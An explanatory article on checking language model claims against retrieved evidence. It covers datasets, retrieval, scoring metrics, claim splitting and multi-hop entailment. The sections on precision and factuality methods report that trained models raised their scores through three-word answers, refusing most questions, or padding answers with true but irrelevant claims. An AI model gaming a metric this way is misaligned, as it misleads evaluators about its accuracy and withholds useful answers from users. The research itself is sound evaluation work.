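# Checking language model claims against retrieved evidence that is noisy, partial or conflicting

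## What does it mean to check a claim against retrieved text?

Claim verification, or automated fact-checking, is the task of finding text relevant to a statement and deciding whether it shows the statement to be true or false. Researchers first proposed it as an aid for journalists. In 2014 Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel assembled 106 claims from fact-checking websites. *FEVER* (Thorne et al., 2018) provided 185,445, enough to train machine learning systems. Claim verification is now also used to check the output of language models, which write fluently whether or not their facts are right. A second program can split a model's answer into statements, search a collection of documents for evidence on each one, and report which statements the documents support.

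### One answer, three claims

Suppose someone asks a language model about the 1992 Los Angeles riots, and it answers: "The Rodney King riots took place in Los Angeles County in April and May 1992. It is the second most populous county in the United States. Most of its residents first heard about the riots from a neighbour."

A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that someone wants a system to check. The answer contains three claims, one right, one wrong and one that nobody can check. A program first splits the answer into atomic claims, short claims that each carry one piece of information, and replaces "It" with "Los Angeles County" so the sentence makes sense alone. The program then searches a document collection, such as Wikipedia, for passages relevant to each claim. The passages it finds form the claim's evidence set. A model called the verifier reads the claim with its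 evidence set and returns a verdict.

For the claim about place and date, the search finds a Wikipedia sentence that puts the riots in that county in those months, so the verdict is *supported*. For the claim about population, it finds a sentence describing the county as "the most populous county in the USA", so the verdict is *refuted*. For the claim about neighbours, the search still returns passages, because a search engine ranks whatever is in its collection. These passages will probably concern the riots, the county and perhaps the news coverage, but none of them covers how residents heard. The right verdict is *not enough evidence*, even though the claim may well be true, and even if a survey outside the collection would settle it.

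An opinion ("the riots were the city's darkest hour") can't be checked against retrieved text because there is nothing true or false to look up. Dataset builders usually remove such sentences, along with predictions.

### Entailment and the fourth verdict

A text entails a claim when a reader of the text would conclude that the claim is true, which is a looser standard than logical proof. Thorne and colleagues told their annotators to ask whether the selected sentences alone gave them "strong reason to believe" the claim. Refutation is just as informal. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, gives the example of a claim that 50% of some group had been vaccinated by February 1st, when the evidence puts the figure at 33% on January 31st. The evidence doesn't strictly contradict the claim, but an annotator may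 judge the claim refuted because a jump of 17 points overnight is hard to believe.

Entailment researchers traditionally give the model a passage, often a single sentence. A verification system has to find the passage first, and the claim may give few clues to what it looks like. Thorne and colleagues use the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". The sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes this claim without mentioning Fiji.

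Schlichtkrull and colleagues use the fourth verdict, *conflicting evidence*, both for sources that disagree with each other and for claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving something out (cherry-picking). *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a competition on the dataset, includes an example. A speaker claimed in 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Total emissions did fall, from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to about 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. Without the fourth label, a reader's verdict would depend on which years they had in mind.

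### True, supported, correctly cited

A sentence in a model's answer can have three properties that are easy to confuse: it is true, the evidence set supports it, and the source it cites supports it. Each can hold without the other two.

Suppose a model falsely claims that Los Angeles County is the second most populous in the country. If the search returns a careless school essay containing the same claim and misses the Wikipedia article, the evidence set supports the claim, and a correct verifier will return *supported*. If the answer also links to the Wikipedia article, the cited source contradicts the claim. If the documents were swapped, so that the answer linked to the essay and the search returned the Wikipedia article, the cited source would support the false claim and the evidence set would refute it. Now suppose a model correctly writes that the county is the most populous, but links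 to a page about its beaches, and the search returns only an article on the riots. The claim is true, but neither the evidence set nor the cited source supports it.

A verdict of *supported* describes how a claim relates to the retrieved evidence. It is a good guide to truth only to the extent that the document collection is reliable and the search is thorough.

When Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT to check a claim about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens, it correctly returned *supported*, but it justified the verdict with a statement that the US Department of Agriculture had never made. The annotators had needed several pieces of evidence and a calculation to reach the same verdict.

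Some citations are invented, but a real source can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, includes an audit of citations that lead to real papers, 3,342 of them produced by the model DeepSeek-V4. A language model compared each of these claims with the cited paper's title and abstract, and judged that 41.2% of the papers supported the claim, 45.8% partly supported it and 13.1% did not. A second grader put the last figure at 7.6%, so the rates are rough. The audit detected no association between a wrong citation and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded, which is consistent with these being separate properties but doesn't prove it. An answer can also accurately represent an unsuitable source. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of 761,495 citations from ten search-equipped models, scored faithfulness to the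 source separately from the source's suitability. By its count, 30.6% of the citations distorted what they cited, and 27.1% came from sources inappropriate to the subject.

### How a search finds passages

The oldest retrieval method still in wide use matches words. BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, scores a passage by how often the claim's words occur in it, gives rare words more weight, and corrects for length so that long passages don't score higher just for being long. It works well for names and dates but badly when the passage uses different words from the claim, such as "doctor" for "physician". Embedding similarity, or dense retrieval, is meant to handle these differences in wording. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the search returns the passages whose lists are closest to the claim's. The system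 that Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues built for *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses 768 numbers per text.

Their system also runs both searches and merges the rankings, which is called hybrid retrieval. Usually, a passage at rank *r* in a list scores 1/(60 + *r*), and the system adds the passage's scores from the two lists. A passage ranked tenth in both lists gets 2/70, or about 0.029, while one ranked first in one list and missing from the other gets 1/61, or about 0.016. A passage ranked moderately high by both methods therefore outscores one that is ranked first by one method and missed by the other. Finally, a slower model reads the claim together with each candidate passage and reranks the candidates. Pavlíček and colleagues rerank at most 40 candidates and pass at most eight passages to the verifier.

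In single-pass retrieval, the system searches once, using the claim itself as the query. Many systems instead have a language model write questions about the claim and search with those. Several of the best teams in the 2024 competition considered this essential.

### Four datasets

To test claim-checking methods, researchers need claims with known verdicts and annotated evidence, which is the passages that human annotators judged to settle each claim. Four datasets supply most of these claims and passages.

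For FEVER, annotators wrote short claims from sentences in the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages, then altered many of them, such as by negation or substitution. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information, and marked the sentences that decided the label. Only about 17% of the claims need more than one sentence as evidence.

For *FEVEROUS*, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) hired annotators to write 87,026 claims, longer than FEVER's, with evidence from anywhere in a Wikipedia article, including table cells. The three labels have the same names as FEVER's but slightly different meanings. If the evidence is a sentence that introduces Shakira as a Colombian singer, "Shakira is Canadian" counts as not enough information under FEVER's guidelines, because she might hold two citizenships. Aly and colleagues told annotators to ask whether the claim would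 mislead them, and count it as refuted, so a verifier that gives it the same label on both datasets will be wrong on one.

*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of 26,171 multi-step claims, which a verifier can settle only by combining several facts. Annotators rewrote question-and-answer pairs about Wikipedia as claims, then replaced names with descriptions from other articles, so that checking some claims requires four articles. Each claim is labelled supported or not supported. The team started with three labels (supported, refuted and not enough information), but in a check of 100 claims, a new annotator's labels matched the majority label only 63% of the time. Merging refuted with not enough information raised the match to 90%.

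Unlike these datasets, AVeriTeC takes its 4,568 claims from the work of 50 fact-checking organisations rather than having them written for the purpose. Annotators recorded the evidence as questions, with answers from web pages that predate the claim, as far as Google's page dates can show. The dataset uses all four verdicts. For the competitions, the organisers added a "knowledge store", which in 2024 held about 955 web documents per claim on average. It includes the annotators' own sources, so evidence is easier to find there than on the open web.

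### Keeping score

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the verifier's verdict matches the annotators' label. It is misleading on AVeriTeC because most of the claims have the same label. Journalists prefer to investigate claims that look false, so 62% of the claims in the original test set are refuted, as are 71.9% of those in the 2025 test set, released with *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025). A program that always answers "refuted" would get those scores. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 53.2% for GPT-4o without evidence on the development set, where always answering "refuted" would get 61%.

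Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It is the share of claims the verifier gets right, computed separately for each correct label and then averaged with equal weight. A verifier that always answers "refuted" gets all the refuted claims right and all the others wrong, so with four labels it scores 25%.

| Dataset | Labels | Most frequent label | Accuracy of always giving it | Balanced accuracy |
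|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, test set | 3 | none (equal thirds) | 33% | 33% |
| HoVer, test set | 2 | none (equal halves) | 50% | 50% |
| FEVEROUS, all claims | 3 | supported | 56% | 33% |
| AVeriTeC, original test set | 4 | refuted | 62% | 25% |
| AVeriTeC, 2025 test set | 4 | refuted | 72% | 25% |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy can give quite different impressions of the same system. On a sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims, 66 of them refuted, the main system of Pavlíček and colleagues reached 65.0% accuracy, one point below the constant answer of "refuted" for every claim. Its balanced accuracy was 57.6%, more than twice the constant answer's. However, balanced accuracy is sensitive to single verdicts in small classes. The sample has only six claims with conflicting evidence, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the average by about four points.

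Some papers instead report macro-F1, which also gives every label equal weight but penalises false alarms as well as misses. *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues, 2020) reports that always answering "false" on a set of political claims scored 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 28.6 out of 100.

None of these measures checks whether the verifier had any grounds for its verdict. Thorne and colleagues therefore gave credit for a supported or refuted verdict only if the system had also retrieved a complete set of annotated sentences, which lowered their own system's score from 50.91% to 31.87%. On the open web, the same fact appears on many pages, so requiring an exact match would be unfair. The AVeriTeC score instead counts a correct verdict only if the retrieved evidence meets a threshold of similarity to the annotated evidence.

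In the original version, the scoring program pairs up to ten of the system's question-answer pairs with the annotators' pairs in the most favourable way, and measures the resemblance of each match with METEOR, a word-overlap measure from machine translation. It then computes

$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

where *n* is the number of annotated pairs and *mᵢ* is the resemblance between the *i*-th of them and its match (zero if it has none). If *u* is below 0.25, the claim scores zero whatever the verdict. Matches of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, for instance, average about 0.27, and the verdict counts; had the third been 0, the average would be 0.23 and a correct verdict would earn nothing.

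Scoring a system by how closely its evidence resembles the annotators' evidence is unreliable. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group of annotators find evidence for 100 of the claims again, the average similarity between the two groups' question-answer pairs was only 0.22, below the cutoff that systems must clear. Often the second group had found different but valid evidence. For a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, one annotator looked up the country's rank in Africa and another looked up the litres consumed per person.

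The 2025 competition changed how it measured closeness, adopting a method from *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024). A language model splits the retrieved and annotated evidence into single facts and measures the share of annotated facts that the retrieved evidence supports, so wording matters much less than before. The best score was 33.17%, against 63% the year before, but the two figures are not comparable because the claims were new, systems had to run on one modest graphics card within a minute per claim, and the 2024 knowledge store had contained the fact-checkers' own articles for some claims. The new method still compares retrieved evidence with one set of annotated facts, which Akhtar and colleagues warn can undervalue evidence that is correct but different. Their full method offsets this by giving half the weight to whether the evidence points to the right verdict. The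 competition used only the share of annotated facts, so a system that retrieves evidence in litres when the annotators used ranks can still score poorly.

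## How is a long answer turned into checked claims and a score?

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked each piece of information in an answer separately against Wikipedia and reported the share that was supported. A single verdict on the whole answer would not show which parts were supported. The short biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 each contained about 35 pieces of information in eight sentences, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

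Two later methods kept this idea and changed the steps. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), extended it beyond biographies and searched Google for evidence. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) tried to check only claims that somebody could in principle verify. All three methods follow the steps of the Los Angeles example and then combine the verdicts into a score. They differ mostly in what happens between extraction and search, where a program may also have to rewrite claims and discard some.

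### Extracting, rewriting and dropping claims

FActScore uses a language model to break the answer into atomic claims. It doesn't replace pronouns, so one of its claims is "His notable film credits include The Game." This does little harm in a biography, where "his" nearly always means the subject, but nobody could check the claim if the answer were about several people. FActScore also extracts everything, including opinions and figures of speech.

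SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and adds two steps. A model first rewrites each claim to replace vague references, then decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check. Both steps are slow. Song and colleagues needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims one at a time with GPT-4, and the fixed text of the two prompts alone cost about $1.70. They also found that the relevance step sometimes discards checkable claims.

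VeriScore does the three jobs at once. The model receives one marked sentence, with up to three sentences before it and one after, and writes only the verifiable claims in the marked sentence, with references resolved. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, with the details of time, place or relation needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" can stay as one claim, although it contains three pieces of information. Song and colleagues don't require claims to be strictly atomic because some statements lose their meaning when split. For example, an answer may assert that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct, and no part of that sentence means much without the rest. Under their definition, GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books contained 2.31 claims per sentence, and its short stories contained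 0.03.

Three raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. The test was not quite fair to SAFE, because the raters had to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance step, which is meant to remove claims not worth checking. They left it out to save time and money.

It is unclear how closely a model's splits match a person's. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced the same number of claims for 211 of 277 sentences, and their wording overlapped heavily. When the numbers differed, ChatGPT usually produced more. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, got a much worse result on 500 Chinese answers. GPT-3.5, given no examples, scored 28 out of 100 against the human lists, even when near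 matches counted. A model trained on 350 of the answers reached 66. Part of the gap is probably wording, since two people can split the same sentence differently without either being wrong.

### Searching and giving verdicts

FActScore takes its evidence from Wikipedia. *HalluLens* (2025) describes SAFE as using GPT-3.5 with Google. VeriScore also searches Google, once per claim, using the claim as the query. Its verifier reads the title, link and snippet of up to ten results but does not open the pages.

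VeriScore's definitions distinguish claims that the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves open. The final score combines the last two as "unsupported", and FActScore likewise has no separate label for refuted claims. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from GPT-4's extractions against the search results, the evidence supported 176, contradicted nine and was inconclusive for 135, mostly because no search result covered some part of the claim. A score of 55% therefore means that the search results didn't confirm the other 45% of the claims, not that those claims are false.

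People agree fairly well on these verdicts. Pairs of FActScore annotators gave the same label to between 88% and 96% of claims, depending on which model had written the biography. All three VeriScore annotators agreed on 82% of a set of 50 claims. But human checking costs about $4 per biography, so all these methods have automatic versions.

### Precision, recall and F1 at K

An answer's precision is *S*/*T*, where *T* is the number of claims checked and *S* is the number that the evidence supports. FActScore is a model's average precision across its answers, excluding questions it declines. When human annotators checked the claims, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%.

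Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind the average: nobody disputes whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but not for something like medical advice, where a wrong dose matters more than several correct dates.

The automatic version reportedly reproduces the human score with an error below 2%. This is the error in the average, where a wrongly accepted claim cancels a wrongly rejected one, so more than 2% of the individual verdicts could be wrong.

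Precision has an obvious weakness, which is that a model can raise it by writing less. SAFE therefore introduced a second quantity, recall at *K*, where *K* is the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain. F1 at *K* combines the two with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

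If *S* is zero, F1 at *K* is zero. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, the evidence supports 16 of them and *K* is 32. Precision is 16/20 = 0.80, recall is 16/32 = 0.50, and F1 is 0.80/1.30, or about 0.62. If the model cuts the answer to its four safest claims and the evidence supports all four, precision rises to 1.00, but recall falls to 4/32 = 0.125 and F1 to about 0.22.

A model can score high on precision while saying very little. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained a model with FAITH, a method meant to make models more truthful, and then asked it for biographies. Its answers were about three words long. It had the highest precision of the six models tested, 0.37 against 0.35 for the untrained model, but its F1 was about 0.04, against 0.37 for the untrained model.

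Refusals can have the same effect when the metric ignores them. On 500 short factual questions, training a model with another method, KnowRL, raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 2.00% to 5.71%. But the trained model refused 93% of the questions, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

A weakness of F1 at *K* is that the score depends on the choice of *K*. Wei and colleagues based *K* on the length people prefer. In *HalluLens*, GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 when *K* is 64 and 66.4 when *K* is 178. Song and colleagues instead set *K* to the median number of claims across all the models being compared, so a model's score depends on which other models are included. Amatya and colleagues rescored the same biographies with different values of *K*, and the untrained model's F1 fell from 0.44 at *K* = 5 to 0.33 at *K* = 29.

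### How splitting causes errors

A claim can lose meaning when a model lifts it out of its paragraph. For *VetScore* (2026), a risk-weighted score for answers to veterinary questions, the developers inspected 120 splits by hand and found faults in 11. Five had shifted the meaning slightly, three had left a claim only partly split, two had an unresolved pronoun and one contained an uninformative claim. Correcting the faulty splits moved the scores of those passages by 0.07 on average, and the average over all 120 by 0.006. If those numbers are typical, a careful modern splitter rarely spoils an overall score, but it can still mislead a reader about a particular sentence. (Even flawless splitting can fail, because true parts can add up to a false whole.)

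Trivial and overlapping claims distort the score more. From a sentence about Napoleon's last home, SAFE extracted four claims: Longwood House is a place, it is a Napoleonic museum, it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. If all four are counted as correct and the next sentence contains a single false claim, precision across the two sentences is 80%, although one of them is wrong. This can distort comparisons between models even if nobody intends it, because a model whose style leads the splitter to extract more claims gets more credit for the same facts.

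Errors also accumulate when a method counts a passage as supported only if every part passes. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects one true part in twenty, and its mistakes are independent. A true passage split into four parts then passes 81% of the time, but the same passage split into 17 parts passes only 42% of the time. Splitting a passage into fewer, longer claims reduces this problem but makes a false detail easier to miss.

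Splitting a claim into parts doesn't always make checking more accurate. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four parts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy in checking them against a given document, had mixed effects on smaller specialised verifiers, and multiplied the cost by two to four. Those claims were already fairly short, and every part was checked against the same document. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests why using the same document matters. Splitting improved verdicts when each part came with evidence chosen for it, but didn't reliably help and sometimes hurt when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

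The best size for a part also depends on the verifier. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) showed that verifiers often do better on claims larger than atomic ones. It proposes DyDecomp, a small trained program that decides when to keep splitting, guided by the verifier's confidence.

Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a splitter with 8 billion parameters, first by having it imitate the splits of a model with 405 billion. They then rewarded it for splits that were in the right format, led the verifier to the correct verdict and met a checklist requiring each part to be checkable, clear on its own and free of added information. The table gives their results on passages of several sentences from ChatGPT's biographies, checked against Wikipedia, and on complete answers from Microsoft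 Copilot, checked with Google. The Copilot figures for FActScore and VeriScore come from *Decomposition Dilemmas*, a 2025 study by Hu, Long and Wang of when splitting helps or hurts.

| Splitting method | Parts per biography passage | Balanced accuracy | Parts per Copilot answer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 17.6 | 61.6% | 72.6 | 50.2% |
| VeriScore | 5.8 | 73.7% | 28.0 | 52.2% |
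| DyDecomp | 1.6 | 77.4% | 1.7 | 50.9% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 4.3 | 81.6% | 30.7 | 55.5% |

On the biographies, splitting into 17 or 18 parts was much worse than splitting into four or five, as expected from the arithmetic above. The pattern didn't hold on similar passages from PerplexityAI, where FActScore's fine splits scored 71.4% and VeriScore's 71.0%.

On whole Copilot answers, every method scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. DyDecomp recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones, as one would expect from a method that hardly splits answers at all. It also used different models for splitting and verifying, so its results aren't strictly comparable. On a second set of whole answers, from ChatGPT, *Decomposition Dilemmas* reports 53.9% for FActScore's splits and 59.6% for VeriScore's. The trained splitter scored 56.4%.

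Overall, the trained splitter beat VeriScore's prompt by about two points in balanced accuracy and macro-F1 across the six test settings. Magomere and colleagues had trained it on the kind of biographies used in four of those settings, which supplied nearly all of the gain in balanced accuracy. More than half of the gain in macro-F1, however, came from the Copilot answers. On the second set of whole answers, the trained splitter did slightly worse than VeriScore's prompt by both measures. The benefit of training is therefore modest and doesn't carry over reliably to other kinds of answer. Good splitting seems to be largely a matter of avoiding faults such as overlap. When the team rated claim lists by hand, FActScore's lists were as complete as any other method's but almost always contained overlapping claims.

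### Faster pipelines

VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check an average answer, which has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims. The program makes 14 model calls to extract the claims, then runs 23 searches and makes 23 more model calls to verify them.

*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) replaces nearly all of these calls with one. It searches with each sentence of the answer before splitting the answer into claims. It then puts the answer and all the snippets, about 186, into a single prompt, and a small model trained on VeriScore's output lists the claims with their verdicts. The whole process is 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for whole models.

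VeriFastScore matches VeriScore less closely on individual claims. It reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same verdict, gave another 18% the opposite verdict and missed 15%. That is good enough for ranking models but rather poor for telling a reader which sentence to distrust. These percentages also measure agreement with VeriScore, whose mistakes VeriFastScore has learned.

VeriFastScore (Rajendhran et al.) also changes the formula by computing recall from all the claims in the answer, *T*/*K*, instead of only the supported ones. The answer with 20 claims and 16 supported would have a recall of 0.625 instead of 0.50, and an F1 of 0.70 instead of 0.62. A model could raise its recall by adding false claims, though this would lower its precision.

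FaStFact (Wan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the amount of searching. According to *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), it relies heavily on the verifier's internal knowledge and looks up evidence for only some of the claims. A verdict from memory requires no search, but it gives readers no evidence to inspect.

ElementCheck, Wang and colleagues' own method, mostly avoids splitting sentences. A model lists the pairs of entities that each checkable sentence connects, such as A and B in "A discovered B in 1970". These pairs form a graph. If all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each pair separately, with the full sentence as context. If any pair is refuted, so is the sentence. If the evidence doesn't settle some pairs, the program writes a new claim about them and searches again.

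To compare the methods, Wang and colleagues traced human-labelled claims from FaStFact's benchmark back to 5,020 sentences in 380 answers, and added two scientific benchmarks. In the table below, every method uses GPT-4o-mini except VeriFastScore, which uses its own model. Coverage is the share of labelled sentences for which a method gave a verdict. The costs are for the 380 answers, and the last two columns are averages over the three benchmarks.

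| Method | Units checked per answer | Searches per answer | Tokens per answer | Coverage | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 94.0 | 58,900 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 33.6 | 30,800 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| VeriFastScore | 28.3 | 19.6 | not reported | 87.9% | 58.4% |
| FaStFact | 17.3 | 4.7 | 22,800 | 44.1% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 17.5 | 21.3 | 25,400 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

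Wang and colleagues rank the methods by coverage times balanced accuracy, which puts ElementCheck first with 52.4 and SAFE second with 51.6. Both scores are only slightly above the 50 that a program would get by labelling every sentence "supported", since it would have full coverage and 50% balanced accuracy. With a stronger model, Qwen3-235B, ElementCheck reached 65.9.

A better comparison uses only the 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FaStFact all covered. ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at telling supported sentences from the rest (73.8% and 74.4%), and FaStFact was well behind at 65.1%. ElementCheck did better than VeriScore (57.1% against 51.8%) only when the verifier also had to separate refuted sentences from those with too little evidence. On the simpler task, ElementCheck matched VeriScore's accuracy with about half as many units to check and a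 third fewer searches, but about a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong.

The second search accounts for much of ElementCheck's accuracy. With the graph switched off and one search per sentence, the verifier caught 16% of the unsupported sentences. Doubling the number of search results lowered that share to 11%. Letting the verifier search again for the uncertain parts raised it to 52%, but the share of supported sentences it recognised fell from 95% to 89%. Switching the graph back on cut the share of sentences needing the extra work from 59% to 21%, with no loss of balanced accuracy.

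### Factuality methods on equal terms

Developers also use these scores to train models. A model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training favours the answers with high scores. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods, including FAITH and KnowRL, which appeared above. The other three reward long answers for the claims that a checking program accepts. FLAME uses FActScore's precision, FactAlign uses SAFE's F1, and FactGRPO uses VeriScore.

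None of the five methods' published results could be reproduced in full. Some of the gains reappeared in their original settings, including a 2.7-point F1 gain for FactAlign's released model. Amatya and colleagues then used all five methods to train the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the trained models on two sets of short questions and two sets of long answers. None substantially outperformed the base model. The only two significant improvements were in biographies, after irrelevant claims were removed. FAITH's precision rose because it gave three-word answers, and FactGRPO's F1 rose by 0.017.

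The study trained each model once, with a smaller budget than the original developers used (about a tenth in FactGRPO's case), so the methods might do better at full scale. It also shows how a model can improve its score without becoming more accurate. Asked for a biography of a garden designer called Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the soil and climate. These claims were true, and the answer scored 0.93 for factuality. Such supported but irrelevant claims appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every model except FAITH's. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. These reductions are upper limits, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the removals they checked.

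The choice of evidence had an even larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in SAFE and found little difference, with the counts of supported and unsupported claims correlating with the original counts at 0.93 and 0.82. These results do not necessarily conflict, because *FactAlign* searched all of Wikipedia rather than a single article, and the correlation can be high even if every score drops sharply. Long answers also tend to have more claims of both kinds, which raises the correlations whatever the evidence.

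Even the first step, extracting claims, is unstable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical less than half the time.

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Both judged that 24 of them weren't claims at all. Where the two agreed on a label, VeriScore matched it 84% of the time. The annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so the precision it reports is probably too low.

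## Why do simple entailment checks fail when a claim needs several steps?

Many verifiers are entailment classifiers, neural networks much smaller than a modern language model. A classifier reads one passage and one claim and outputs separate probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither (the neutral case). Developers typically train these classifiers on pairs of single sentences, and most can read only a few hundred words at once. A program with several passages therefore runs the classifier on each separately and has to combine the results.

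A common rule keeps the highest entailment score. If the claim is *c* and the passages are *e₁* to *eₙ*, the score is

$$s_{\max}(c) = \max_{j}\; P(\text{entailment} \mid e_j, c)$$

and the verdict is *supported* if the score passes a threshold such as 0.5. This makes sense when one passage settles the claim, since four irrelevant passages shouldn't outweigh it. But the rule needs such a passage to exist. *MiniCheck*, which uses it, makes the assumption explicit: claims must be "atomic enough" for a single document to support them.

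The alternative is to give the verifier all the passages together:

$$s_{\text{joint}}(c) = P(\text{entailment} \mid e_1, e_2, \ldots, e_n, c)$$

The two scores can be far apart, because several passages can jointly entail a claim that none of them entails alone.

### The founder of Acme

Take the claim "The founder of Acme was born in France" and this evidence set:

1. Mira founded Acme.
2. Mira was born in Alder.
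3. Alder is in France.

Anyone who reads all three sentences will conclude that the claim is true, but a good classifier that reads them one at a time will give each a low entailment score, perhaps 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The highest score is 0.10, so the verdict is *not enough evidence*.

Combining the three scores more cleverly wouldn't help. Suppose the second passage were "Nora was born in Alder". The evidence would no longer support the claim, but the score for that passage should hardly change, because the claim mentions neither Mira nor Nora. The program would receive almost the same three numbers in both cases. None of them reflects whether the founder and the person born in Alder are the same.

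Splitting the claim first doesn't help much either. The useful parts would be "Mira founded Acme", "Mira was born in Alder" and "Alder is in France", and nobody can write those without already knowing the names. The third passage is also hard to find. It shares only "France" and "in" with the claim, so a search that uses the claim as its query will rank many other pages above it. (Some systems plan several searches for this reason.)

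Real multi-step claims also often use a description where a simpler claim would use a name. *Enhancing Multi-Hop Fact Verification with Structured Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season drives a Ford Fusion in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series. The evidence identifies the driver of that car as Patrick Carpentier, so a verifier has to work out that he was the 1997 Rookie of the Year.

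### Failed checks and incomplete support

A claim may fail a check against one passage because the wrong passage was chosen. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) shows how often this can happen in human-written proofs. The study used a collection of logic problems in which people had written out each step of the solution and cited the premises it rested on. A language model translated each step into formal logic, and a solver called Z3 then tested whether the cited premises could all be true while the step was false. If they couldn't, the premises entailed the step.

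Z3 checked 1,305 steps from 386 proofs, and 230 steps failed. Ansari and Liza repeated the test on those 230 with all the problem's premises instead of only the cited ones, and 191 passed. One proof's conclusion was that some German politician had belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. One premise described Heinrich Schmidt as a German politician, and another listed his two memberships. The annotator had cited only the second premise.

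When Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 steps by hand, they found 21 human reasoning errors, 11 translation errors and seven errors in the dataset. Counting every failed check as an error would have given an error rate of 17.6%, but confirmed reasoning errors made up only 1.6% of the steps checked.

The proofs are an easier case than retrieved evidence because every necessary premise was available and irrelevant ones don't cause a solver to make errors. The proportions therefore may not carry over to web search. Even so, the study shows that a failed check against a small piece of evidence is weak grounds for calling a claim unsupported.

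### Other ways a passage can mislead a classifier

A missing link, such as the location of Alder, is only one source of error. Some claims require arithmetic or a comparison that no passage contains. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the claim that a shop is open two days a week, where the document mentions that it opens on Monday and that it opens on Tuesday. A verifier has to count the days and have some reason to think the list is complete. Similarly, to check whether Mira was still running Acme when it moved to Paris, a verifier has to compare the dates of her tenure from one passage with the date of the move from another.

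Mistakes about scope are subtler. In a transcript quoted in *MiniCheck*, one speaker says that airlines describe weather and labour problems as outside their control. Another replies that he understands about the weather, but that labour is the airlines' own responsibility. A language model summarised this as airlines arguing that both factors are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The second speaker disagrees only about labour, and to notice this the verifier has to match each part of his reply to the right part of the first speaker's statement.

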